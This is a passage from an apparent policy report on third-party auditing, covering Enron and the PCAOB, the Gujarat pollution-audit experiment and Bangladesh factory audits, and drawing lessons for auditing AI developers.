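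Participants who saw both scores still delegated too little. They avoided the lemons, but they handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and earned about 20% less than they would have by delegating everything. Even a thorough and honest audit may therefore leave some people more cautious than the evidence warrants. Participants could also rely on the scores more than real customers can, because the researchers set them and nobody had a product to sell. Companies that choose their own figures have reason to publish the flattering ones and withhold the rest, so Erlei and colleagues argue that disclosure rules must be hard to game.

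## Financial auditing after Enron

Financial auditing offers evidence on trust from people with money at stake. The United States abruptly changed its law on auditing company accounts in 2002, so economists can compare how investors behaved before and after. The change followed the collapse of Enron, an energy company that filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, a few weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, had approved the accounts every year.

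### How Andersen came to approve the accounts

Enron hid debts and losses in partnerships that looked independent. Under the accounting rules of the time, a company could leave such a partnership out of its own accounts if outsiders controlled it and had put in capital worth at least 3% of its assets. Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran some of the partnerships himself and made millions from them. At least one fell short of the 3% test. Others promised to cover losses on Enron's investments, but they would have had to pay largely in Enron shares, so the protection shrank as the share price fell.

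Three Enron directors, Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002), investigated the partnerships for the board. In *Report of Investigation*, they concluded that Andersen "did not fulfill its professional responsibilities" in its audits and failed in its duty to tell the board about its concerns over Enron's controls. Andersen had earned $5.7 million for advising on how to account for some of the deals it then audited, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002).

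That advice was a small part of Andersen's business with Enron. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, and several of Enron's senior accountants had previously worked for Andersen. In February 2001 Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They had doubts about the partnerships but noted that fees might reach $100 million a year, and they decided to keep Enron. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods. After Enron complained about him, Andersen stopped him from working on Enron's accounting questions.

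The $25 million a year that Enron paid for the audit alone would have given its auditor a strong reason to keep the company happy. A ban on consulting would not have removed that incentive, so the consulting fees don't deserve all the blame.

In October 2001, as regulators began to ask questions, Andersen staff shredded Enron documents. Prosecutors charged the firm with obstruction of justice the following March, and a jury convicted it in June. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but Andersen had long since stopped auditing. Andersen's collapse showed that a failed audit could destroy an auditor. It also left only four firms large enough to audit most of the biggest companies, which makes it harder for a regulator to threaten any of them with closure.

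### What the collapse did to confidence

Congress assumed that confidence had fallen, and a House committee's inquiry covered the effect on markets of "reduced confidence in corporate financial statements," according to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*. Measuring that loss is harder. Chaney and Philipich, in *Shredded Reputation* (2002), looked at the share prices of Andersen's other clients. If investors had stopped believing Andersen's audits, those shares should have fallen on bad news about Andersen, even though the companies had done nothing new. The shares fell relative to the market in the three days after Andersen admitted shredding documents, and those of its Houston office's clients fell further.

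Nelson, Price and Rountree disputed this in 2008, concluding that other news could explain the falls. Andersen had many clients in the energy industry, especially in Houston, and other news was pushing energy shares down on the same days. It is therefore uncertain how far investors marked down Andersen's clients in particular, rather than losing confidence in company accounts generally.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

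Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, a month after WorldCom, a telecommunications company that Andersen also audited, admitted to an even larger fraud. The Act limited the consulting that auditors can do for the companies they audit. An auditor may no longer keep a client's books, design its financial computer systems, do its internal auditing or provide several other services, though it may still give tax advice if the client's audit committee approves. That committee, which consists of independent directors, also hires and supervises the auditor, a job that managers had often done. The choice of auditor therefore stayed within the company, which still pays for the audit. Researchers later ran an experiment in Gujarat, India, that changed who pays.

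The Act also made executives personally responsible for their company's financial reports. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify each annual and quarterly report, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. This makes it harder for them to claim, as Enron's leaders did, that they had left the accounting to others.

Section 404 is about internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent and catch errors in its accounts, such as a rule that the employee who orders goods can't also approve the payment. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess these controls, and section 404(b) requires the outside auditor to examine them too and give its own opinion. Weaver's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings* explains that 404(a) applies to all public companies, while many smaller ones are exempt from 404(b). For AI, the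 nearest equivalent to 404(b) would be an audit of how a developer makes and checks its safety decisions.

Finally, the Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the model for the body that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI auditors. It ended more than 50 years in which the profession had regulated itself, as *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* notes. Any firm that audits American public companies must register with the PCAOB. Its inspectors make yearly visits to firms with more than 100 such clients and visit smaller firms at least once every three years. They read the auditors' files for a sample of audits and check whether the evidence supports the opinion. The PCAOB can fine auditors or bar them from the work. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, appoints the PCAOB's board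 and approves its budget and rules.

Inspectors publish the faults they find in individual audits without naming the client. They keep their criticisms of a firm's overall quality control secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. This gives firms a strong reason to fix them, but it also denies investors the information they would most want about the firm as a whole.

### Whether investors believed the accounts more

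The best evidence on trust comes from *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020), which studied how share prices react to earnings news. When a company reports a higher profit than investors expected, its share price usually rises. The size of the rise depends partly on whether investors believe the figure.

A standard model shows why. Suppose that the true surprise in a company's profits has variance V, and that the reported figure adds error or manipulation with variance N. If both are normally distributed and average zero, a rational investor's best estimate of the true surprise is

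V / (V + N) × the reported surprise

If V and N are equal, the investor believes half of the reported surprise. If better auditing cuts N by half, the share rises to two-thirds. The same report then moves the price more, even though the company's prospects have not changed.

A simple comparison of prices before and after 2002 would prove little, because so much else changed in those years. Gipper and his co-authors used the fact that the new oversight reached companies at different times. The date for a given company depended on who its auditor was, when inspectors got to that auditor, and when the company's financial year ended. Two similar companies could thus report profits in the same season with only one of them under the new regime. In simplified form, the test fits this equation:

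price change = a + b × surprise + c × (surprise × oversight)

Here "oversight" is 1 for a company that the regime has reached and 0 otherwise. The number b is the usual reaction to a surprise, and c is the extra reaction that comes with oversight. Anything that affected all companies, such as a general recovery in confidence, should not show up in c.

The estimate of c was positive, meaning investors reacted more strongly to earnings news after oversight began. They also traded more shares when companies filed their annual reports.

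The study shows only that investors' trust in an existing system of audits rose when somebody began to check the auditors. It can't show how much trust an audit itself creates, because all the companies had auditors both before and after the checks began. Many of the investors studied accounts for a living, whereas the general public has little reason to read an annual report and might not have noticed the checks.

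### What changed inside companies and audit firms

Stronger reactions would be a bad sign if the accounts were no more reliable than before, so it matters whether the audits improved. DeFond and Lennox tested this in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017), using year-to-year differences in what inspectors found at each audit firm. After inspectors reported more faults in a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm declared more clients' controls ineffective. Those clients' accounts contained misstatements at the time, which suggests that the firm was catching real problems and not just protecting itself by declaring controls ineffective indiscriminately. Its fees also rose, as one would expect if it was doing more work.

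A 2008 study by Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues also provides some evidence about the audited companies. It examined accruals, the parts of a company's accounts that rest on estimates, such as how many customers will never pay. Companies that reported weak controls had less reliable accruals than others. When an auditor later confirmed that a company had fixed its controls, the company's accruals became more reliable.

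These are changes in conduct and, in the second case, in results. Neither study surveyed accountants about norms, such as whether they would contradict a superior or whether a colleague who objected, as Bass did at Andersen, would now get a hearing. Better accruals could come from a changed culture or simply from a new approval step in the software. Inspectors judge an audit by its files, so auditors have a reason to improve the files first. In 2024 the PCAOB's staff began interviewing people at the six largest firms about their culture, but they had nothing comparable from 2002 and so could not say whether it had improved.

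Some of the most direct evidence on norms is discouraging. In 2022 the SEC fined EY, one of the four big audit firms left after Andersen's collapse, $100 million because many of its auditors had cheated on exams, including the ethics exam required to qualify as an accountant. By then, EY had been through nearly two decades of annual inspections.

KPMG, another of the four, cheated on the inspections themselves. In 2015, after poor inspection results, it hired a PCAOB employee who brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits that inspectors planned to examine. People still working at the PCAOB leaked later lists. KPMG staff reviewed the chosen audits and improved the files before the inspectors arrived. The firm dismissed five partners in 2017, after someone inside reported the leak, and the SEC fined it $50 million in 2019 for the scheme and for cheating on training exams. The scheme would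 have made KPMG's audits look better without improving those that weren't on the list. Inspectors can judge the rest of a firm's audits from a sample only if the firm can't predict which audits will be in it. AI assessments have the same problem when the developer knows which tests the assessor will run.

### What it cost

Early estimates of the cost of section 404 were much too low. In 2003 the SEC estimated that managers' own assessments would cost an average of $91,000 per company a year, before auditors' fees. A 2005 survey of 217 mostly large companies by Financial Executives International, a trade association, found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million, including auditors' fees. Differences in the work and companies covered can't explain the whole gap. In 2007 the PCAOB let auditors concentrate on the riskiest controls, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest companies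 from the auditor's check.

The SEC now proposes to exempt about 1,700 more companies from the requirement, which could cost accounting firms more than $400 million in fees, as Umesh (2026) reports in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*. That averages roughly $235,000 per company. Only companies with at least $2 billion of publicly held shares would still need an auditor's opinion on their controls. The SEC estimates that these are 19.2% of companies but account for 93.5% of the total value of publicly held shares, according to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*.

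Those figures suggest that the plan would relieve small companies with little downside. It would also exempt every newly listed company for five years, including technology companies worth more than $1 trillion. If an AI developer sold shares to the public, its investors would have only its managers' word during those years that its financial controls worked.

### Recent inspection results

The PCAOB's main measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A deficiency", which means the auditor didn't gather enough evidence to support its opinion. The accounts may still have been correct. The table gives the rates for the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), taken from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* and its later report, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*.

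| Inspection year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four audits with a deficiency | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found serious gaps in 46% of the audits it checked in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Even so, more than 20 years after Enron, inspectors were finding such gaps in about a quarter of the audits they checked at the most experienced firms.

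The drop to 8% is hard to interpret. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) points out that improvement should slow as a rate nears zero, but here it sped up. The timing is also suspicious, because the rate jumped in 2022, the first year of a chair who had promised stricter enforcement, and fell furthest in 2025, the year she left. A lower count may only mean less reporting, as with the problem logs of nuclear plants.

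Lenient inspectors can't be the whole explanation. In 2025 they still found deficiencies in about a third of the audits they checked at BDO and Grant Thornton, the two largest firms after the Big Four. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that they also faulted 66% of the brokerage audits they inspected. The Big Four may really have improved, since their deficiency rate had already begun to fall in 2024 under the stricter chair. A second team could settle the matter by inspecting a sample of the same audits without knowing the first team's findings.

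### A smaller overseer

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work into the SEC. The plan failed only because the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that it didn't belong in a budget bill. In July the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left at the request of the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins. The PCAOB completed 28 disciplinary cases over audits that year before she left and five afterward, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. More than 98% of the year's $17.6 million in penalties were imposed before she left.

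Demetrios Logothetis took over the PCAOB in February 2026. His board has approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, down from about $400 million in 2025. It has also approved a five-year plan to find faulty audits faster and concentrate enforcement on misconduct that costs investors money. Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, quotes him as wanting to "get back to the basics". He also wants a permanent inspection programme for the auditors of brokerages, which suggests he does not intend to wind the PCAOB down. But Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, reported in August that the PCAOB also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, and Ellis (2026) calls the PCAOB "defanged".

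The board has also loosened the standard for how audit firms control the quality of their own work. In June it proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. It voted for an easier version of the standard in September, and the SEC approved it in November, to take effect on 15 December 2026.

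None of this required repealing Sarbanes-Oxley. A government that appoints an overseer's board and approves its budget can weaken that overseer within a year, and proposals for an AI equivalent would have to account for this risk. If Gipper et al. are right that investors value this oversight, investors should start to trust earnings news a little less once they notice the change. The figure they are most likely to see, an 8% deficiency rate, may not alert them to it.

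### How far the lesson carries over to AI

Financial auditors work from agreed standards, such as rules for when a company may count a sale as revenue. Accountants may argue over hard cases, but two auditors with the same documents should usually reach the same answer. Nobody has comparable rules for when an AI model is safe enough to release, so an AI auditor has little to judge a model against beyond the developer's own safety framework.

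Financial auditors also eventually find out about many of their mistakes. A company that has invented its profits tends to run out of cash, as Enron did, and companies must publicly correct accounts that turn out to be materially wrong. DeFond and Lennox used those corrections to check whether auditors were criticising the right clients. Serious AI accidents may be too rare to give auditors that kind of feedback.

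About 6,000 companies file accounts with the SEC on its domestic forms, and new oversight of auditors reached companies at different times, so researchers could estimate its effect on trust. There are too few frontier AI developers to repeat the study on them, even if a government introduced oversight of their auditors one company at a time.

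## Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act left American companies paying their own auditors, so the evidence from finance can't show what happens when somebody else pays. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested this. In 2009 and 2010, four economists and the state's pollution regulator stopped a random half of a group of factories from choosing and paying their own auditors, while the rest kept hiring theirs. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the auditors' reports from both groups with independent measurements of the same pollution.

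### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1995 farmers sued Gujarat's state government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from an organisation that helped fund the experiment. The Gujarat High Court responded by ordering yearly outside audits of the factories most likely to pollute, on top of inspections by the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The Board had about 20,000 plants to regulate and too few staff to inspect them all.

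Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the Board. The rules already contained several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI audits. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. They could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the Board could disqualify them for false reports. The audits were still poor, even with the kind of compulsory rotation that three former chairmen of the SEC had unsuccessfully asked Congress for after Enron.

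Low prices were the clearest sign of trouble with the audits. A proper audit of a textile plant, including sampling and laboratory work, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, or about $800 at the time. Plants that hired their own auditors reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, and both auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At such prices, auditors must often have skipped measurements and made up the numbers. An honest auditor who charged the full cost would have lost business to rivals who offered a more favorable report for less.

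The Board considered the reports useless as evidence and barely reviewed them. Manufacturers then used that neglect as an argument for abolishing the audits. The High Court rejected their argument in 2010 and ordered the Board to make sure the data did not "collect dust in the archives", according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016).

### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery placed 233 of them in a reformed audit scheme and left 240 under the old rules.

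In the reformed scheme, the researchers chose an auditor at random for each plant, and the plant had to accept that auditor. They paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. They also sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods. Auditors knew the odds of a repeat reading but not where or when it would happen.

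The fourth change, made in the second year, tied auditors' pay to their accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers took the gap between the auditor's reading and the repeat reading, and divided it by the standard deviation, which measures how much readings of that pollutant usually vary. They averaged these gaps into one score per auditor. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

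Near the end of the second year, the college teams also repeated the auditors' readings at a sample of plants still audited under the old rules. The researchers did not warn the auditors or pass the results to the Board, so the repeat readings showed how often auditors lied when they thought nobody would check.

### The auditor's choice

An example with invented figures shows why the researchers changed several things together. An auditor visits a plant that breaks the pollution limit. Real measurements cost the auditor 25, and making up the numbers costs 5. A plant that chooses its auditor pays 20. If the auditor reports a pass, the plant and others like it will hire that auditor again, which is worth another 30 in future profit. If the auditor reports a failure, that work goes to a rival. Under the reformed scheme, the fee is 45 and future work doesn't depend on the verdict. An auditor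 caught lying loses 200 in business. Repeat measurements raise the chance of being caught from 1% to 20%, which raises the expected cost of lying from 2 to 40.

| Who picks and pays the auditor | Repeat measurements | Gain from an honest report | Gain from a false pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant | No | 20 − 25 = −5 | 20 − 5 + 30 − 2 = 43 |
| The plant | Yes | 20 − 25 = −5 | 20 − 5 + 30 − 40 = 5 |
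| A central pool, by lottery | No | 45 − 25 = 20 | 45 − 5 − 2 = 38 |
| A central pool, by lottery | Yes | 45 − 25 = 20 | 45 − 5 − 40 = 0 |

Auditors earn more by reporting honestly only under the last arrangement, which combines repeat measurements with independent payment. Repeat measurements alone are not enough, because a reputation for leniency still brings in clients, and neither is independent payment alone, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee can save money by skipping the visit. With both in place, the plant would have to bribe the auditor with more than 20 to get a false pass, and tying pay to accuracy would raise that amount further.

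Different figures would give different results. For instance, repeat measurements could work on their own if the penalty for lying were large enough. But Duflo and colleagues make the same general argument, that each part of the reform is easy to defeat without the others.

### What auditors reported and plants emitted

Under the old rules, auditors reported about 85% of pollution readings as within the legal limit, but repeat measurements at the same plants found that 56% were. Auditors therefore falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

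The false readings also clustered just under the limit, which for suspended particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors placed 73% of plants between three-quarters of that limit and the limit itself, where the college teams found only 19%. A reading just under the limit passes without looking suspiciously low. Auditors reported some plants as much dirtier than they were, presumably because writing down a standard pass cost less than taking a measurement.

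The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to between 5% and 6%. But auditors in the reformed scheme still reported 39% of particle readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

About six months after the last audit visits, a survey of both groups found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the reformed scheme. For one common measure of water pollution, the oxygen that waste takes out of a river as it decays, one standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre, so a fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The legal limit was 30 and the average reading was 191, so a plant could cut that much and still break the law.

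Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The fall in air pollution and the rise in the share of readings within the limit, from 57% to 60%, were both small enough to be chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules also made the average reduction larger. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They had reason to think those readings were genuine, because the plants had long records of heavy pollution, but the size of the effect is less certain than the change in the auditors' honesty.

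The Board's penalties explain why the dirtiest plants responded most. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the Board usually threatened to close the plant or had its electricity cut off. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases when pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, so an accurate report posed little risk to a plant slightly over the limit.

### The same auditors under two sets of rules

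Duflo and colleagues compared reports from audit firms that worked in both groups, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the reformed scheme than at a plant that paid it directly. That gap was at least as large as the gap across all auditors. Auditors volunteered for the reformed scheme, but this comparison suggests that the scheme changed how they behaved and did not just attract the honest ones.

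Some of the gap might in principle come from real differences between the plants. When the researchers compared these firms' reports with repeat measurements at the same plants, they again found more honest reporting under the reform. But this sample was much smaller, and the result could be due to chance.

In Gujarat, the same firms, with the same training and equipment, reported honestly or dishonestly depending on who had hired them and who might check their work. This suggests that a regulator could not fix bad audits through ethics courses, stricter exams and better recruitment alone. Accreditation tests whether an auditor can do the work, and these auditors evidently could. The audit fee was enough to tempt them, even without consulting fees like Andersen's.

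### Limits of the experiment

The four changes were introduced together, and there were too few plants to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues have weaker evidence on two of them. The pollution that auditors reported in the reformed scheme had been drifting down, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just when pay for accuracy began. Auditors who had recently had a reading repeated at a plant under the old rules became more accurate at other plants under those rules, apparently because they realised that their readings there might be checked too. Neither comparison was randomised, so other causes are possible.

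The experiment also lasted only two years. Auditors and the college teams might have started colluding if they had met year after year. The reform cost an estimated $1,300 per plant and brought an estimated $7,300 in benefits, mainly from lower pollution, but the researchers call these figures "far from definitive".

The researchers didn't measure safety culture. They didn't ask managers or workers whether they cared more about pollution or felt freer to report a leak. A manager who fears losing the plant's electricity can run the treatment equipment properly without caring more about pollution. The researchers also didn't ask people living near the plants whether they trusted the audits, and the reports went only to the plants and the Board.

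### Why more inspections did less

The same economists ran another experiment with the Board at the same time, published later as *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). They doubled the rate of government inspections at some plants and required the Board to choose the extra visits at random. These plants complied only slightly more than the others. Duflo and colleagues report in an earlier version of the paper that these plants were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking the rules, but that the Board found no more extreme polluters, meaning plants polluting at five times the limit or more.

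This is probably because the Board already knew roughly which plants polluted most. When it chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In a simulation based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections the Board chose itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The random inspections mostly reached plants whose violations were too small to bring a serious penalty.

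Every plant in the audit experiment was due for an audit anyway, and the lottery helped by stopping plants from picking friendly auditors. In the inspection experiment, the lottery decided which plants got attention, so chance replaced the inspectors' knowledge. An overseer could sensibly choose auditors by lottery and use its own judgment to decide which companies need the closest look.

Inspections and citations both more than doubled while pollution hardly changed, so the number of either would have been a misleading measure of success. The Board's targeting was far from perfect because it still had poor information about individual plants. The economists conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

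### What Gujarat kept

The Board's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but they needed the High Court's permission to change a scheme the court had created, and the reform took effect only in January 2015. J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, announced in the press release *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* that the state would assign auditors at random and double-check their work.

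The Board carried out only some of the changes it had approved. It built random assignment and fixed fees into its software, but as of 2019 it had not introduced repeat measurements at the plants, according to 3ie. Officials read through the audit reports instead. A former official said the Board had adopted the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie suggests that a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have been the obstacle. The Board had not approved pay for accuracy.

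Gujarat thus kept auditors independent of their clients but left out the checks that catch false reports. Officials who read a report can spot a missing page or an odd pattern, but they can't tell whether anyone took the sample. This arrangement matches the third row of the table in the invented example, where a false report is still profitable. Real auditors may be more honest than the example suggests, since they no longer have a client to please. The experiment doesn't show whether they are, because it tested only the full package of reforms.

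Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the scheme but did not adopt it. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national Environment Audit Rules, which require auditors to be randomly assigned and forbid them to have a financial interest in a project or to check their own earlier work. The rules leave the amount and method of auditors' payment to later guidelines. They are also inconsistent about who picks the auditor, because their list of an auditor's duties includes audits assigned by the project's own developer. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary, warns that unclear authority and a lack of transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. In March 2026, the ministry chose the National Productivity Council, a government body, to run the national scheme, and application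 forms for auditors will be "available soon", according to the Council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*.

### What an AI audit scheme could copy

Payment from a central pool is the easiest of the four changes to copy. AI developers could pay a levy into a fund that pays the auditors, an option that Brundage and colleagues mention. Setting the auditors' fees is harder. The researchers in Gujarat could set a flat fee because they knew what it cost to sample waste water, but audits of AI companies vary much more in scope. A fee set too low would bring back the incentive to skip the work, so whoever runs the fund would have to decide what each audit must cover before setting its price.

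Random assignment needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year, and more firms wanted to join the scheme than it could use. Frontier AI has few qualified auditors, and some would have to withdraw because they own shares in the company being audited. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which would suit AI. If only two or three teams were eligible, a public body could appoint one for several years. The most important condition is that the company can neither choose the auditor nor dismiss it over a bad report.

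Repeating a measurement works as a check only if a second team can measure the same thing. In Gujarat, a second team could put the same instrument in the same chimney ten days later, and a large gap between the readings was good evidence of a false report. Some findings about AI can be checked in the same way. If an auditor reports that a model refused 97% of a set of dangerous requests, a second team can put the same requests to the same version with the same settings. This may be easier than with pollution, because a company can store an exact copy of a model, while the smoke the first team measured is gone. The scheme would have to require the company to keep that copy and auditors to record exactly what they did.

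Many of the most important findings about AI companies are judgments, such as whether a safeguard is adequate, whether managers listen to the safety team, or whether the next model is likely to be dangerous. Two honest audit teams could disagree about any of these, so disagreement would not show that either had lied. A second team could still check whether the first had held the interviews it described and seen the documents it cited. Like a PCAOB inspection, this check could expose missing work but might not reveal a wrong conclusion.

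Paying auditors for accuracy depends on repeating their measurements, so it could cover only the parts of an AI audit that a second team can repeat. A bonus for reproducible test scores would also give auditors a reason to spend their time on those scores and neglect the parts of the audit that rely on judgment. A flat fee, with the threat of losing accreditation for false reports, would distort the work less.

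An AI scheme would also need a regulator that can impose severe penalties and sometimes does. Before the experiment began, Gujarat's regulator could already cut off a plant's electricity, and it sometimes did. Accurate reports reduced pollution only where they made a severe penalty likely. If a bad audit had no consequences for an AI developer, the same four changes might produce truthful reports that the company could ignore.

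## Factory safety audits in Bangladesh before and after Rana Plaza

Gujarat's factories hired auditors because a court ordered it, but in the clothing trade the pressure comes from customers. Western brands buy clothes from factories they don't own, and since the 1990s campaigners have held the brands responsible for conditions inside. Thousands of companies responded by adopting codes of conduct for their suppliers, on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire exits, and using "social audits" to check that factories follow them. *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2016) cites estimates of hundreds of thousands of social audits a year, in an industry worth $80 billion.

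### What a social audit covers

A brand, a trade body or the factory itself hires an auditing firm, whose staff tour the factory, read its records, talk to workers and list the violations they find. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) describes the checklist of one of the largest auditing firms. Its health and safety part had 28 yes-or-no items: seven on emergencies (such as blocked exits), five on fire safety, eight on toilets and eight on the work floor. It had no category for the strength of the building.

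A bad audit report also had limited consequences. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social audits in the textile industry*, purchase contracts enforce price, volume, delivery date and quality, but don't include the code of conduct or the audits. A manager who leaves a fire exit blocked to avoid a late shipment therefore doesn't breach the contract. Audits also generally exclude a factory's subcontractors.

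### Ali Enterprises

In August 2012 the Italian company RINA certified that Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, met SA8000, an international standard for working conditions, including health and safety. Three weeks later a fire trapped hundreds of workers in the building, which had barred windows and only one open exit, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inspectors certified Pakistani factory as safe before disaster*. The fire killed 260 people, according to ECCHR, a human rights group that takes legal action against companies.

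Several layers of oversight had failed. RINA, which was overseen by an accreditation agency along with the other certifiers, had left the audit to a subcontractor in Karachi. The factory's main customer, the German discount chain KiK, had also sent in outside auditors four times. In a statement in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi*, KiK maintains that the auditors kept returning until they had no fire safety findings left, the last time in December 2011.

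RINA (2018) argues that the factory met the standard when it was audited, two months before the fire, but had stopped meeting it by the time the fire broke out. That could be true of the exits, since anyone can lock a door after an auditor leaves. The bars on the windows are less likely to have been new. Even if RINA is right, buyers were relying on a certificate that no longer described the factory. Brundage and colleagues want findings about AI systems to lapse when a system changes, but that works only if somebody notices the change.

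The non-profit that runs the SA8000 standard suspended its work with RINA in Pakistan. In 2018 survivors and campaigners complained to the Italian office that handles disputes under international guidelines for multinational companies. After months of mediation, RINA refused to sign an agreement that would have led to payments to the families and required it to improve its audits, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*.

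### Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building in Dhaka, Bangladesh, that housed several clothing factories, collapsed and killed 1,134 people. Two of the factories had gone through the audit process of the Business Social Compliance Initiative, an industry scheme, according to *Oversight and accountability in the social auditing industry*. The German testing company TÜV Rheinland had audited one floor of the building in June 2012. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Bangladesh* (2018), a German government office rejected a complaint against the company in 2018 because the audit had not covered the building's structure.

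Critics reply that the auditors did comment on the structure. According to ECCHR's *More for show than safety*, the audit report described the building's construction quality as good, although nobody had asked the auditors to assess it. ECCHR also accuses the auditors of missing child labour and forced overtime, which social audits are meant to find.

The two disasters call for different remedies. Fire safety was part of the Karachi audit, so a better auditor might have caught the danger. At Rana Plaza, an honest and thorough auditor could have completed the whole checklist without examining the weakness that killed people. Few buyers who heard that a factory there had passed an audit would have known that the checklist left this out.

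### How the choice of auditor affects the findings

Two audits that use the same checklist can produce different results. Short and colleagues studied 16,795 audits that one firm carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory by different teams, adjusting for factors such as the year and the number of earlier audits. Auditors found an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

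Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand did, and 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before. All-female teams reported 6% more than all-male teams, and mixed teams 7% more. This may be partly because most of the workers were women, who people in the industry say spoke more openly to female auditors. Auditors also reported about one more violation for every seven extra courses they had taken in auditing skills, but a graduate degree made no measurable difference.

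The effect of payment seems small compared with the change in Gujarat once plants stopped choosing and paying their auditors. This is probably because the brands in this study nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. Paying an auditor may matter less if the factory has little say over whether the audit happens. The firm also assigned its staff mainly by language and availability, which was not random but makes the comparisons fairer.

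But Short and colleagues had no independent measurements like those in Gujarat, so they couldn't count the violations that every audit team missed. Without such measurements, it's also hard to tell why a factory's fourth audit found 2.8 fewer violations than its first. Conditions may have improved, or managers may have learned what auditors look for. Hugill and colleagues found that factories improved more when journalists and campaigners could expose them, when brands took a cooperative approach to monitoring and when auditors were highly trained, but they too measured improvement by what auditors reported.

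### The Accord

Within a month of the Rana Plaza collapse, brands and two global trade unions agreed to a different system, the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013). It was a binding five-year contract. If a brand broke its promises, a union could take the dispute to a steering committee with equal numbers of company and union seats, chaired by the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. Either side could then appeal to an arbitrator, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce the arbitrator's decision.

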